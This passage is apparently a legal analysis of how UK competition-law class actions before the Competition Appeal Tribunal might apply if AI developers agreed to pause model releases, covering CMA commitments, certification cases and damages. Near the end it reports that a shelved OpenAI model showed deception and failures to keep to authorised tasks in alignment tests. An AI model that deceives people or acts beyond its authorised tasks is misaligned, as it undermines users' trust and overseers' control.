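Lawyers had announced an opt-out claim by mid-January 2026, when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) discussed it. Litigation Finance Insider reported that Burford Capital had agreed to fund the claim. The Competition Appeal Tribunal received the application on 24 June 2026 (case 1782/7/7/26), according to its *Notice of an Application to Commence Collective Proceedings* (2026). The proposed class representative is a company controlled by Mark McLaren, who also ran the successful claim against vehicle shipping lines.

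The claim covers about 715,415 people who bought new homes since October 2015. McLaren's economists estimate damages of about £4.5 billion, 45 times what the housebuilders paid under the commitments. Hausfeld's *Landmark £4.5 billion legal claim launched against UK's biggest housebuilders* (2026) gives a range that starts at £2.2 billion, or about £3,000 per buyer. When the CAT published the notice in July, it had not yet decided whether to certify the claim, and the housebuilders had not yet had to answer it in full.

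#### How far the CMA's work helps McLaren

The two sides describe the CMA's decision differently. Inside Housing's *Major house builders probed by CMA face class action lawsuit* reported that Vistry, one of the housebuilders, stressed it had settled "without any admission of liability". A lawyer for the buyers spoke of "the CMA's findings". Vistry's description is more accurate, because the CMA expressed only concerns and a preliminary view.

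McLaren's formal case is more careful. He accepts that the claim is standalone but says the CMA's decision "informs" it. He argues that the Competition Appeal Tribunal may consider the decision before trial, when it assesses the strength of the claim and the evidence likely to become available. This closely matches what the Supreme Court allowed in *Evans*. For the trial itself, he wants the documents the housebuilders gave the CMA.

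He might also cite *Gasorba* (2017), in which the Court of Justice held that national courts must take account of a European Commission decision to accept commitments, and may treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as an indication, or even prima facie evidence, of a breach. However, that ruling relied on national courts' duty to cooperate with EU institutions, so it may not apply to the CMA. It is also difficult to reconcile with *Evans*.

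The CMA's evidence also covers only part of the claim period, because its investigation focused on 26 months and the claim runs for more than ten years. The CMA did not estimate any effect on house prices either.

#### Whether AI developers could end a case this way

The CMA would probably accept commitments more readily for an information exchange between AI developers than for a secret slowdown. Under its procedural guidance, it is very unlikely to accept commitments for secret cartels, including agreements to restrict output. A published pause would not be secret, so the CMA might accept commitments for it.

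The developers could, for example, promise to keep launch dates out of their incident reports while continuing to exchange details of dangerous faults. This might resolve the CMA's concerns about their future conduct, but customers could still claim for losses they had already suffered. Developers should therefore assume that anything they give the CMA during such a case could later reach a claimant.

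### How far informal reassurance protects developers

Companies can also approach the CMA before they act. Its chief executive, Cardell (2026), wrote to a government minister about cooperation between broadcasters. She said the CMA cannot give individual businesses legal advice, but may step in if uncertainty about the law is deterring useful cooperation. She also warned that third parties can claim compensation "without any action from the CMA".

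The CMA gives its most generous reassurance on environmental agreements. In its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), it promised not to fine companies that discussed such an agreement with it beforehand, provided that they withheld nothing relevant and dealt with any concerns it raised. It has published informal opinions under this policy. In November 2023, for instance, it told the Fairtrade Foundation that a plan for supermarkets to buy more bananas, coffee and cocoa on Fairtrade terms was unlikely to cause concern.

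That promise covers fines, not damages. The CMA can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a company that followed its advice would have a good argument against a fine even without the promise. A claimant seeking damages does not have to prove intent or negligence. The Competition Act also does not require the CAT to follow CMA guidance, but the CAT must apply a block exemption, because that is legislation that exempts a whole category of agreement.

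For agreements to combat climate change, the CMA's guidance counts benefits to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the products concerned. AI developers defending a pause would want to count the benefit to the whole population of avoiding a catastrophe in the same way. But the CMA reserved this approach for climate change, and even for climate agreements the CAT could decide that the Supreme Court's judgment in *Sainsbury's* requires a stricter test.

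Informal reassurance still has some practical value. A funder may be less willing to back a claim if the CMA has examined the agreement and raised no objection. A request for guidance would also give developers a dated record of why they thought the restriction was necessary, a record Network Rail lacked in *Achilles*. But the record could also hurt them. If they told the CMA that a pause would last three months and it lasted a year, a claimant would ask them to explain the difference.

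#### AI safety

Cardell gave higher education, recruitment and pay, medicines, and environmental agreements as examples of areas where the CMA has clarified the law. AI safety was not among them, but she did not present the list as complete. On medicines, the CMA said in 2023 that it would not prioritise investigations into certain arrangements between manufacturers whose drugs are used together. A similar statement about joint testing of AI models would reduce the risk of an investigation but would not affect private claims.

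In a July 2024 joint statement on AI competition, the CMA and its American and European counterparts said they would closely scrutinise claims that making AI products work together would sacrifice privacy or security. Developers who give safety as a reason for limiting competition should expect similar scrutiny.

### A decision that there was no breach

A formal decision in the developers' favour would help them most, but the CAT could still reach the opposite conclusion, because section 58A makes only infringement decisions binding.

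The CMA's findings of fact might have more effect. Suppose it found that Anthropic spoke to OpenAI a month after deciding to delay a model. Section 58 covers findings relevant to an alleged breach as well as a proven one, and the only appeal that counts is the accused company's. A company the CMA had cleared would have no reason to appeal. Read literally, the section could therefore bind subscribers to a finding they never had a chance to challenge.

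The subscribers would ask the CAT to use its power to direct otherwise. They could point to *Evans*, where the Supreme Court thought it unfair to use findings against banks that had not taken part in the earlier case. Developers would reply that Parliament wrote section 58 as an exception to the ordinary rule. The subscribers' argument seems stronger if nobody represented their interests during the investigation. A consumer body with a sufficient interest can also appeal to the CAT against a no-breach decision, but normally has only two months to do so.

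### What the claimant loses

McLaren's application illustrates the extra work. He lists six issues common to the class members' claims. An infringement decision would probably have settled two of them for the period it covered: what information the housebuilders exchanged, and whether that broke the law. Without one, his lawyers and economists have to prove both against well-funded opponents. A longer trial also makes his insurance more expensive.

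Without a CMA investigation, a claimant suing AI developers would be worse off than McLaren. The claimant would have no collection of documents to request and no official description of what the companies had told one another, only public statements like those in *Buist*. The housebuilders' case is therefore weak evidence that funders would back a claim about AI safety when the CMA had not investigated. Burford agreed to fund McLaren after a 20-month investigation into conduct that may have cost each buyer thousands of pounds, whereas AI subscribers might have lost £10 each.

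A lack of CMA findings can also hurt defendants. Developers that want to rely on safety benefits need evidence of them, and the CMA might have gathered some from independent experts. A developer confident in its reasons for a pause might prefer an investigation to years of uncertainty.

### How the CMA wants public and private enforcement to fit together

On 21 October 2025, nine days before it closed the housebuilders' case, the CMA (2025) published its response to the government's review of opt-out claims. It described public and private enforcement as parts of a single system, in which private claims compensate victims and extend enforcement to cases the CMA cannot take on. But it said that opt-out claims can be long and expensive, with uncertain results for consumers, and that their growth has increased demand for the specialist lawyers and economists that public enforcement also needs.

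If the CMA and a private claimant pursue cases over the same conduct at once, they may reach different conclusions and duplicate work. In its response to the *Opt-out collective actions regime review*, the CMA suggested that the CAT could pause the private claim for a limited time, particularly if the public investigation was nearly finished. A pause would delay compensation for AI subscribers, but it might give them an infringement decision to rely on.

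The CMA also wants to protect companies that reveal secret cartels. A company that receives immunity from fines can still owe damages to its own direct and indirect customers, and to other victims who cannot obtain full compensation elsewhere. The CMA proposed full immunity from damages for the first company to report a cartel that the authorities could not otherwise have proved. This immunity might encourage a developer to expose a secret agreement to slow development. It would probably not help a member of a published safety pact, because the CMA would already know about the pact.

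The CMA asked for a power to order compensation itself. It thought this would work best where many consumers had each lost a small amount and the effect on prices was reasonably clear. AI subscribers would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The power would apply only after the CMA had found a breach, so subscribers would still have to sue if the CMA took no action.

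## Getting a consumer class certified

A class representative cannot pursue a claim for the whole class until the CAT certifies it, even with evidence of an agreement and a plausible case that it broke the law. Certification is AI developers' best chance to end or shrink the case before they have to pay for disclosure and trial.

The CAT's 2015 rules deal with the representative in Rule 78 and with the claims in Rule 79. A representative who wants an opt-out claim has to satisfy the CAT on seven points:

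1. **The representative** would act fairly and adequately for the class, has no material conflict of interest with its members and could pay the defendants' costs after a defeat.
2. **The class** is identifiable, so that anyone can tell who belongs to it.
3. **The issues** are common, meaning that the members' claims raise the same, similar or related questions.
4. **Collective proceedings** are a suitable way to bring the claims. The CAT considers, among other things, the size and nature of the class, whether aggregate damages would suit the claims and whether people could get redress another way.
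5. **The benefits** of the case justify its costs. Rule 79(2) makes this part of suitability.
6. **The expert's method** gives the class a realistic prospect of proving loss.
7. **Opt-out** is a better basis than opt-in. Rule 79(3) adds two considerations here, the strength of the claims and whether opt-in proceedings would be practicable.

### How Merricks lowered the bar

In 2017 the CAT refused to certify Walter Merricks's claim against Mastercard. It doubted that anyone could find enough data to show how far shops across the economy had passed on card fees over 16 years. It also saw no way to divide the damages according to what each shopper had lost.

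The Supreme Court overturned that approach in December 2020. Lord Briggs, who gave the majority judgment, said that suitability depends on how collective proceedings compare with individual ones. A single shopper who could show some loss would get a trial even if the data were patchy, because judges estimate damages as well as they can. The CAT should not hold a class to a stricter standard, and it does not have to match each member's payment to that person's loss.

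The court also held that the strength of a claim does not matter to certification, unless the claim is weak enough for the CAT to strike it out. Strength matters only to the choice between opt-in and opt-out. Lord Sales and Lord Leggatt, who helped to write the judgment in *Evans v Barclays* five years later, were in the minority and warned that opt-out claims for aggregate damages were open to misuse.

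Under *Merricks*, developers could not defeat certification of a class of AI subscribers merely by pointing out that nobody can calculate exactly what an unreleased model would have been worth. They could still challenge the expert's proposed method for estimating that value.

### Gormsen v Meta and the expert's method

The CAT takes its test for the expert's method from the Canadian case *Pro-Sys v Microsoft* (2013). The method must be credible, fit the facts of the case and offer a realistic prospect of showing loss across the class. There must also be some evidence that the necessary data exist. The expert does not need results yet, but the CAT wants a plan that could lead to a workable trial.

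Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal academic, failed this test at her first attempt. She wanted to sue Meta on behalf of about 45 million UK Facebook users, arguing that the company had abused its dominance by demanding too much personal data in return for access. Users paid nothing, and her expert's estimate of their losses started from Facebook's profits, which came from advertisers. In February 2023 the CAT declined to certify the claim because it was not persuaded that Facebook's gains from the data measured users' losses.

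The CAT gave Gormsen six months to produce a better plan. She returned with a model of what Facebook might have paid users for their data if users had been able to bargain, and the CAT certified an opt-out claim in February 2024. Her claim was one of two that year that were certified only after new evidence and a second hearing, according to Linklaters' *CAT refuses certification in Riefa v Apple and Amazon*.

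A claimant suing AI developers could easily repeat her original mistake by treating a developer's savings as its subscribers' losses. If a slowdown saved a developer £1 billion on computing power, its subscribers would not necessarily have lost £1 billion.

### Riefa v Apple and Amazon and the independent representative

Christine Riefa, a professor of consumer law, was the first representative to be refused certification outright after the Supreme Court made it easier to obtain in *Merricks*. She sought £500 million for about 36 million people over a 2018 agreement between Apple and Amazon, which allegedly kept independent resellers of Apple products off Amazon's marketplace. The average loss would have been about £14. The case closely resembled a possible claim by AI subscribers because it involved small losses, a huge class and a standalone allegation of an agreement.

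The CAT objected to Riefa as representative. At the first certification hearing, it questioned whether she could stand up for the class against her own funder and solicitors, as Brick Court Chambers' *CAT’s first outright refusal to certify a class action* (2025) explains. In January 2025 it ruled that, despite her later evidence, she had not shown enough independence from them or enough understanding of her role. It said a representative cannot be "merely a figurehead" for proceedings that lawyers conduct, according to Legal Futures' *Class action representative “too reliant” on her lawyers*.

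HSF Kramer's *First rejection of a UK competition class action* (2025) notes that Christine Riefa could not amend the claim and reapply. The CAT also refused her permission to appeal. Its July 2025 order in *Christine Riefa Class Representative Limited v Apple Inc. & Others* (2025) dismissed the proceedings and dealt with costs.

In September 2026, however, the CAT allowed a consumer claim over the same 2018 deal between Apple and Amazon to go ahead, as The News International's *Apple and Amazon face revived UK consumer lawsuit over marketplace pricing* (2026) reported. Developers that defeat a representative by challenging their independence may therefore face the same allegation from a better-prepared one.

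### Evans v Barclays and the pressure to settle

Phillip Evans wanted to sue the banks in the chatroom case on behalf of people and businesses that had exchanged currencies during the chats. He relied on two European Commission decisions that had found infringements by object. Evans estimated the damages at £2.155 billion before interest, for tens of thousands of class members ranging from individuals to large financial institutions.

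Evans's difficulty was causation. The Commission had found that the chats let traders coordinate "occasionally", using information that stayed valuable for minutes or at most hours. Evans assumed that a bank had given customers worse prices on every trade in 11 currencies for as long as one of its traders belonged to a chatroom. He included automated trades, although the Commission had looked only at trades made by telephone. He also claimed for customers of other banks, on the theory that weaker competition had worsened prices across the market. His expert used an overcharge of 18%, the median in a survey of other cartels.

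After a five-day hearing with 15 expert reports, the CAT concluded in 2022 that the claim was weak enough to strike out. It gave Evans another chance to explain the causal link, but two of its three members decided that he could proceed only on an opt-in basis, which they accepted would probably end the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2023, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it in December 2025.

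*Evans (Respondent) v Barclays Bank Plc and others (Appellants)* (Sales, Leggatt and Rose, 2025) explains why a weak claim should not have the advantages of an opt-out procedure. A defendant that loses an opt-out case owes damages for the whole class, even though many members are expected never to collect their share. That risk, together with the cost of the defence, can lead a company to settle a claim it would probably win. The justices traced this concern to a 2012 government consultation, in which ministers said they did not want defendants with winnable cases to settle simply to avoid the risk.

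The justices therefore approved a sliding scale: the weaker the claim, the harder it is to justify opt-out proceedings. A claim can survive a strike-out application and still be too weak for them. The justices expected that the CAT could form at least a provisional view of the merits in many cases, if not most. They also rejected the idea that disclosure might make up for the weakness of Evans's claim. Judges can estimate a loss roughly, but they need a plausible account of how the breach caused it.

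The CAT judges whether opting in is practicable by asking whether a reasonable person in a class member's position would do it. If so, the claim should generally be opt-in. In *Evans*, 342 institutions with annual turnovers above £50 million accounted for about £1.1 billion of the claim, an average of more than £3 million each. These institutions could have opted in if they wanted to sue. Smaller traders could not realistically have done so, but the CAT was entitled to give them less weight because their claims were a tiny fraction of the total.

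The Court of Appeal had treated the likely collapse of the case as a powerful reason to allow opt-out proceedings. The Supreme Court held that this was relevant but not decisive, and that the CAT should start with no presumption in favour of either opt-in or opt-out proceedings.

Slaughter and May led the appeal for JPMorgan, and its *FX collective proceedings* calls the ruling a significant shift because earlier Court of Appeal decisions had suggested that opt-out certification would usually be appropriate. HSF Kramer, which represented another of the banks, describes a higher bar "especially for claims involving non-consumer classes". Both firms were on the winning side, but HSF Kramer's qualification is accurate and important here, because Sales and colleagues described the paradigm case for opt-out proceedings as a large class of ordinary consumers who had each lost a small sum.

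The judgment is less helpful to consumers on causation. Evans already had an official finding of an infringement by object but still could not show that it had caused the losses he claimed. Even if subscribers persuaded the CAT that a coordinated slowdown was a restriction by object, they would need a credible account of the losses it had caused them.

### Closer control in 2026

A £6.3 billion consumer claim against Amazon is the clearest sign of a stricter approach in 2026. The Association of Consumer Support Organisations (ACSO) alleges that Amazon's "price parity policies" allowed it to charge merchants higher fees, which they passed on to shoppers. ACSO relies on both the Chapter I prohibition and the ban on abuse of dominance, according to Monckton Chambers' *ACSO successfully resists Amazon’s application to strike out its UK class action* (2026).

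Amazon already faced two certified opt-out claims about its marketplace, one for consumers and one for retailers (Monckton Chambers, *Collective actions certified in Amazon Buy Box Case*, 2025). Amazon asked the CAT to strike out ACSO's claim because of the overlap. The earlier consumer class covered everyone who had bought a product on Amazon's UK marketplace from October 2015 to June 2023, as the CAT recorded in *Association of Consumer Support Organisations Ltd v Amazon.com, Inc & Ors* (2026).

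The CAT refused to strike out the new claim but told ACSO to amend its application. It also proposed that ACSO and the existing consumer class jointly instruct single experts (McCall and Mernick-Levene, *Welcome to the jungle*, 2026). In October 2026 the CAT gave ACSO provisional approval to proceed, but only if it agrees to coordinate parts of its case with the two earlier claims (Law360, *Amazon £6B Price Inflation Class Action Gets Provisional OK*).

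That condition could matter if separate law firms filed one claim for ChatGPT subscribers and another for Claude subscribers over the same slowdown. The CAT could make them share an economist and a timetable, which would save the developers from answering the same allegation several times. A flaw in the shared economist's method could then damage every claim.

Outright refusals have also become less rare. According to RPC, in August 2025 the CAT struck out and refused to certify a claim by David Rowntree, the drummer of Blur, against the Performing Right Society, which collects royalties for songwriters. It refused the salmon claim in the same financial year.

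But other rulings went against defendants. Amazon's only ground of appeal against the certification of Robert Hammond's consumer claim was that the CAT had taken the wrong approach to funding (Court of Appeal, *Professor Andreas Stephan v Amazon.Com, Inc & Ors*, 2026). In February the Court of Appeal rejected Amazon's challenges to both the consumer and retailer claims (Osborne-Crowley, *Amazon Loses Bid To Halt £4B Class Actions Over 'Buy Boxes'*, 2026). In June the CAT refused to decertify a £785 million claim by app developers against Apple and thought the claim might be "unusually strong" (Law360, *Apple Loses Bid To Decertify £785M App Store Class Action*).

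The CAT therefore now expects representatives to run and explain their cases better, but it still certifies large claims against technology companies. Government plans to tighten the certification test could change this.

### Drafting a class of AI subscribers

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that none of them would release a more capable model for the first six months of 2027. A representative might propose this class:

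> All consumers domiciled in the UK who paid for a ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini subscription between 1 January and 30 June 2027.

Assume that it has five million members.

#### Choosing the representative

An established consumer body would be a safer choice as class representative than a lone academic recruited by the lawyers. The representative would need to understand how the funder's return would affect the class, and be able to show when they had questioned their lawyers' advice. The developers would look for links between the representative and a rival company that stood to gain from the case.

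A claim about safety could also divide the class. Some subscribers might think the pause is sensible and not want to challenge it. They could opt out of a claim for damages, but an injunction ending the pause would still affect them. A representative who asked only for damages would largely avoid this conflict.

If two people applied to represent the class, the CAT would have to choose between them. Before reaching the Supreme Court, Evans spent years competing with another applicant, Michael O'Higgins.

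#### Identifying the members

The developers' billing records would identify most subscribers, which would make this class easier to define than the class of shoppers in *Merricks*. The definition would need to make clear whether it covers people who get an AI model as part of a larger bundle, pay through Apple's or Google's app store, or use a subscription that their employer buys. The representative could limit the class to people who paid personally for a plan whose main feature was the AI service.

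The end date would be harder to choose. A six-month delay to one model might also delay its successor, so people who subscribed in late 2027 might have lost out too. A later date would increase the damages, but the expert would have to predict what two generations of models would have been like if they had been released on the original schedule.

Evans's claim for customers of other banks shows the risk of including subscribers to AI services outside the agreement. Providers of those services might have improved them more slowly because they faced less competition, but relying on this would add another uncertain step to the causal argument.

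#### Finding common issues

The CAT would have to answer the same main questions for every subscriber: whether the companies made an agreement, whether it broke competition law, whether it met the section 9 exemption and how long it delayed new models. These should easily count as common issues.

Loss varies more across the class. OpenAI might have had a much better model ready in January, and Anthropic not until May. Someone on a £20 monthly plan would also have lost a different amount from someone on a £200 plan. The expert could deal with this by dividing the class by product and price, and *Merricks* does not require a separate calculation for each person.

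Some subscribers may have lost nothing from a later release because they preferred the model they already had. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. The expert would have to explain why the later release still left subscribers worse off overall.

#### Suitability, costs and benefits

Collective proceedings would suit this class better than individual claims because a single trial could settle the common questions for everyone. However, the CAT must consider voluntary redress schemes when it decides whether a collective claim is suitable. If the developers gave affected subscribers a free month, they could argue that the class already had redress.

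At £10 each, the class would claim £50 million, and the representative alone might spend £20 million or more. If only 5% of the class collected their money, which the CAT considered a realistic take-up in *Merricks*, 250,000 people would receive a total of £2.5 million. The developers would have a serious argument that the case was not worth its cost.

The representative could answer that the developers had payment details for almost everyone and could credit their accounts automatically, which would be a much stronger distribution plan than asking people to fill in a form. HSF Kramer argues that, after *Evans*, the CAT may have more freedom to refuse a claim on costs alone, a possibility the tribunal has accepted in principle since at least 2022. But costs would not usually rule out the larger claims that attract commercial funding.

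#### Putting the method to the test

The class would be most likely to fail at first on its expert's method. The CAT would want to know which models the agreement delayed, how the delay harmed subscribers and which documents or data could prove it. An expert who simply took a percentage from a study of price-fixing cartels would invite comparison with *Evans*. The CAT would have good reason to doubt that figure because those cartels raised the price of existing products, whereas these developers withheld a new one.

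A credible plan might compare the developers' internal release schedules from before and after the agreement, then estimate how much more subscribers valued the delayed models than the ones they had. The class representative would need some reason to think that those schedules existed and had changed, but would not need a final figure for the loss, which would be measured at trial.

Including free users would considerably weaken the method. It could multiply the size of the class, but they paid nothing for the service and would not have lost money from a pause. Gormsen's revised claim shows that users of a free service can obtain certification if the expert identifies something of value they should have received, which in her model was payment for data. It is hard to see an equivalent payment for waiting six months for a better chatbot, so a sensible representative would leave free users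 out.

#### Opt-in or opt-out

Most subscribers would have lost far too little to bother joining an opt-in claim. Few people signed up to the Consumers' Association's football shirt case, even though a regulator had already proved the breach. The class therefore looks, in terms of practicability, like the consumers the Supreme Court had in mind for opt-out proceedings.

The CAT's guide suggests that opt-in proceedings may work if the class is easy to identify and contact. The developers could rely on this, as many consumer defendants could not, because they can show a notice to every active subscriber, and joining might take one click. But the guide also points to a small class with high individual losses, which this class is not. The argument would probably fail, because a notice would reach people without giving them much reason to join over £10.

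Including a few small businesses on ordinary paid plans need not prevent an opt-out claim. The Supreme Court accepted that the CAT could include a minority of larger claims in an opt-out case made up mainly of small consumer claims. The argument for opt-out is weaker for large customers, and in September 2026 Amazon asked the CAT to make bigger merchants opt in to the retailers' claim (Law360's *Amazon Says Big Sellers Should Opt In To £2.7B Class Action*).

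The strength of the claim is the bigger obstacle. In *Evans*, the weakness of the claim and the practicability of opt-in proceedings both favoured opt-in. AI subscribers could have a doubtful case on the merits but no practical alternative to opt-out. The Supreme Court did not have to decide how weak a consumer claim must be before the CAT should refuse opt-out proceedings, even if that ends the claim. Norris-Jones, Brady-Banzet and colleagues (2026), in *Access To Justice*, stress that the appeal courts should leave that balance to the CAT unless it makes a legal error. The losing side would therefore have limited grounds for appeal.

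The representative's prospects would therefore depend heavily on the evidence available at the start. If the only evidence were the executives' public statements from September 2026, the CAT would probably notice that they showed agreement that AI should slow down, but not that a particular product was delayed. It might tell the representative to try again, refuse opt-out proceedings or strike out the claim. A dated plan to launch in January, followed by messages in which rivals agreed to wait until July, would supply much of the missing evidence. With that evidence and a class limited to paying customers, opt-out certification would be likely.

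The safety defence would probably not prevent certification, because the developers bear the burden of proving it and the CAT does not hold a full trial of the merits at this stage. But a developer could still use it to argue that the claim is weak. Records showing that the pause followed a failed test for a dangerous capability, and ended once engineers fixed the problem, would be much more persuasive than a general statement about the risks of AI.

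## Working out what AI subscribers lost

At trial, the class representative would have to estimate the subscribers' losses, and this is probably the weakest part of a consumer claim. In a price-fixing case, an economist can compare invoices from the cartel period with prices before and after it. If AI developers agreed to slow down, subscribers would still have the service they chose at the price they agreed to pay. The CAT would have to decide how much better off they would have been with a model that no one outside its developer had used.

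Damages for breaches of competition law follow the ordinary principles of tort, the law of civil wrongs (Beard, *Quantification of Damages*, 2023). The CAT therefore tries to put class members in the financial position they would have been in if the developers had obeyed the law.

### The possible losses

**A higher price** is the easiest loss to claim. The *Competition Act 1998* defines an overcharge as the difference between what a buyer paid and what they would have paid without the breach. A slowdown could cause an overcharge even if the developers never discussed prices, because a company that expects no new models from its rivals has less reason to offer discounts.

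**A worse product for the same price.** Suppose OpenAI had planned to give its £20 subscribers a better model in January but waited until July because of a pact. The developers would point out that the subscription terms promised no particular model by any date. A competition claim does not depend on what the contract promised, though the point might defeat a claim for breach of contract. An economist could estimate what the old model would have cost if better ones had been on sale. If the estimate is £18 a month, each subscriber was overcharged £2 a month.

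Justin Gutmann, who also brought the train-fare claims, is suing Apple, alleging that it abused its dominance by slowing down iPhones through a software update without being open about it. His application estimated the loss from poorer performance and reduced functionality at £853 million or more, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's summary (2022). That is about £33 for each of the 26.1 million users in the proposed class.

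Apple argued that there was a "fundamental disconnect" between the abuse Gutmann alleged and the loss he proposed to measure (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2023). AI developers could raise a similar objection if an expert measured subscribers' general dissatisfaction with a chatbot instead of the value of the delayed model.

In March 2026 the CAT struck out parts of Gutmann's claim, including the part about phones that already had the feature when people bought them, according to One Essex Court's *Competition class action against Apple partially struck out* (2026). Developers might make a similar argument against people who first subscribed during a pause and knew what they were buying. But the Apple ruling was about whether there had been an abuse, and an agreement between rivals would have limited those subscribers' choices from the start.

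**Late access to a better model** could also harm people who would have paid for it. They would lose consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what it costs. Someone who would have paid £20 a month for a model worth £35 a month to them loses £15 for each month of delay.

The consumer organisation Which? is claiming this type of loss from Apple over its iCloud storage service. Some members of its class bought no storage at Apple's price but say they would have bought some at a lower one. Others say they would have received more storage in a competitive market. Apple objected that these losses depended on consumers' subjective valuations, but the CAT refused to strike out the claims for them, as Monckton Chambers' *CAT refuses Apple’s strike out of claim for “foregone consumer surplus”* (2026) reported in May.

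The iCloud ruling helps AI subscribers because the CAT accepted that going without a product might be a loss that the law compensates. The ruling might even help free users who would have upgraded, although a class representative would struggle to identify them. But the CAT decided only that the claim was arguable, so Which? still has to win the point at trial.

### Why subscribers cannot claim the developers' profits

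A class could not claim as damages what a developer had saved through a slowdown. In the leading case, Devenish Nutrition had bought vitamins for animal feed from members of several cartels. The European Commission had fined the cartels' members a total of €855 million. The suppliers argued that Devenish had passed the higher prices on to its own customers and so had lost nothing. Devenish asked for the suppliers' wrongful profits as an alternative to ordinary damages.

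In *Devenish Nutrition Ltd v Sanofi-Aventis SA (France) & others* (2008), the Court of Appeal refused to award the wrongdoer's gain. Lady Justice Arden said that tort law aims to compensate for loss. She held that an earlier decision prevented the court from making such an award and that ordinary damages would be adequate anyway. In *BritNed v ABB* (2019), the court applied the same principle to a power-cable cartel and overturned the part of an award that reflected what ABB had saved by taking part.

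AI consumers have one advantage over Devenish because they are at the end of the supply chain. Developers could not argue that these consumers had passed the loss on.

Exemplary damages are unavailable too, because the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lifted the general ban on them in competition claims but kept it for collective proceedings.

### The Facebook users' appeal

Liza Lovdahl Gormsen's claim against Meta has tested whether people can recover money for something a company took from them even if they cannot show an ordinary financial loss. Her main argument is still that Facebook would have paid users for their data in a fair bargain. Meta replied that it would never have paid, and that no online platform of this type pays users. If the CAT agreed with Meta, the users might have no ordinary loss.

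Gormsen therefore asked to add a claim for "user damages", meaning the fee that a reasonable owner would have charged for permission to use the data. Judges have long used the example of someone who rides another person's idle horse without permission. The rider owes a hire fee even if the horse comes back unharmed and nobody else wanted it that day. The fee for Facebook's data would be worked out from a hypothetical negotiation, so it would not matter that Meta would have refused to negotiate.

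Meta argued that *Devenish* prevented the CAT from awarding user damages in competition cases. The Court of Appeal ruled against Meta on 29 July 2026 in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen*. Lord Justice Green said that *Devenish* concerned the wrongdoer's profits and that nobody in that case had claimed user damages. He found it strongly arguable that *Devenish* does not rule them out. The court did not decide whether Facebook users are entitled to them, which the CAT will consider at a ten-week trial due to start in October 2028. *Gormsen* also concerns abuse of dominance, not an agreement between rivals.

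User damages would probably not help AI subscribers. Facebook allegedly took and used valuable data, but developers who slow down take nothing comparable from their customers. In the Supreme Court case *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), a business had broken a promise not to compete. Lord Reed said that if the other side had lost no profits or goodwill, it was difficult to see what else it could have lost. Subscribers are in a similar position, because they have lost the chance that competition would bring them a better product, not an asset that somebody else has used. They could cite Green's remark that competition law is a "prime candidate" for extending the remedy, but they would still have to identify what the developers took.

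Green also gave an example that shows why a slowdown is harder to value than an unfair price. If a company pays users 50 units for data when it should have paid 90, the underpayment of 40 is both the abuse and the loss. Proof that developers agreed to wait from January to July would establish the length of the delay, but the CAT would still have to work out how much money subscribers lost because of it.

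### The ChatGPT subscribers' suit against Microsoft

In October 2025, 11 ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in the Northern District of California. Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI had to buy its computing power only from Microsoft, a competitor, and that Microsoft restricted the supply. The subscribers say this raised prices, made ChatGPT slower and less capable, and delayed new features. These losses cover all the main types that a UK class might claim over a slowdown.

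Their best evidence is a change in June 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google. According to the complaint, OpenAI's prices per token, the unit of text that software developers pay for, immediately fell by 80%. ChatGPT also gained more powerful models and image features that had been delayed. The complaint calls this a "natural experiment". Published accounts of the subscribers' case in *Buist v Anthropic* include no similar before-and-after comparison.

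But the 80% fall does not measure what ordinary subscribers lost. Two plaintiffs paid $20 a month in 2024, and those who still subscribed in October 2025 were paying $19.99 or $20. Their price had not fallen when Microsoft relaxed the restriction, so they would have to value the improvement in quality. Microsoft could also argue that something else caused token prices to fall. The complaint itself describes a price war that the Chinese company DeepSeek started earlier that year.

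A UK class could look for a similar change at the end of a pause. If developers launched much better models within days and many people moved to more expensive plans, an economist could use those choices to estimate how much subscribers had lost by waiting. If few people upgraded or switched, the CAT might conclude that subscribers had lost little.

### What developers would have released without the pact

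OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). If OpenAI had also belonged to a pact that prohibited new releases that autumn, its subscribers could have recovered damages for going without GPT-6.1 only by showing that OpenAI would otherwise have released it. Even then, the problems the *Wall Street Journal* reported with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks would have made the model less valuable.

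A government can also cause a delay. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in October. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A pact that also kept those models off the market during those 19 days would have made no difference to subscribers.

Both interruptions were short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. Similar interruptions might explain part of a six-month delay, but developers would need separate evidence to explain the rest.

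The class representative could challenge the claim that a delay was independent in several ways:

- **The safety standard might come from the pact.** If rivals had agreed on the test that a model failed, the CAT would have to ask what test its developer would have chosen alone.
- **A developer might have been willing to wait only because its rivals were waiting too.** Internal papers might show that it would have repaired the model faster, or released it with extra safeguards, if Google had been about to launch.
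- **One developer's reason does not cover the others.** If OpenAI would have waited but Anthropic would have launched in January, some ChatGPT subscribers could have switched to Claude.

Developers could also question how much of the benefit would have reached an ordinary subscriber. Without the pause, they might have reserved the new model for a £200 plan or set tight limits on its use. Engineers might also have improved the model during the pause, so that customers received a better one in July than they would have in January. The CAT would have to weigh any such improvement against the loss caused by the delay.

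When a loss depends on what a third party would have done, English courts can award damages for a lost chance. For example, if there had been a 50% chance that the US government would have blocked a model for the whole period, the CAT might reduce the damages by about half.

Arguing that a delay would have happened anyway could also undermine the developers' defence of the pact. To obtain the section 9 exemption, they might say that no company would have paused alone, then argue on damages that each would have. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different companies or different months. For example, OpenAI might have paused alone for one month but needed its rivals' cooperation for the other five. That would support an exemption for the last five months and mean that the pact caused no loss in the first. Developers that gave the same explanation for the whole delay would have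 to choose between the two arguments.

### The presumption that cartels cause harm

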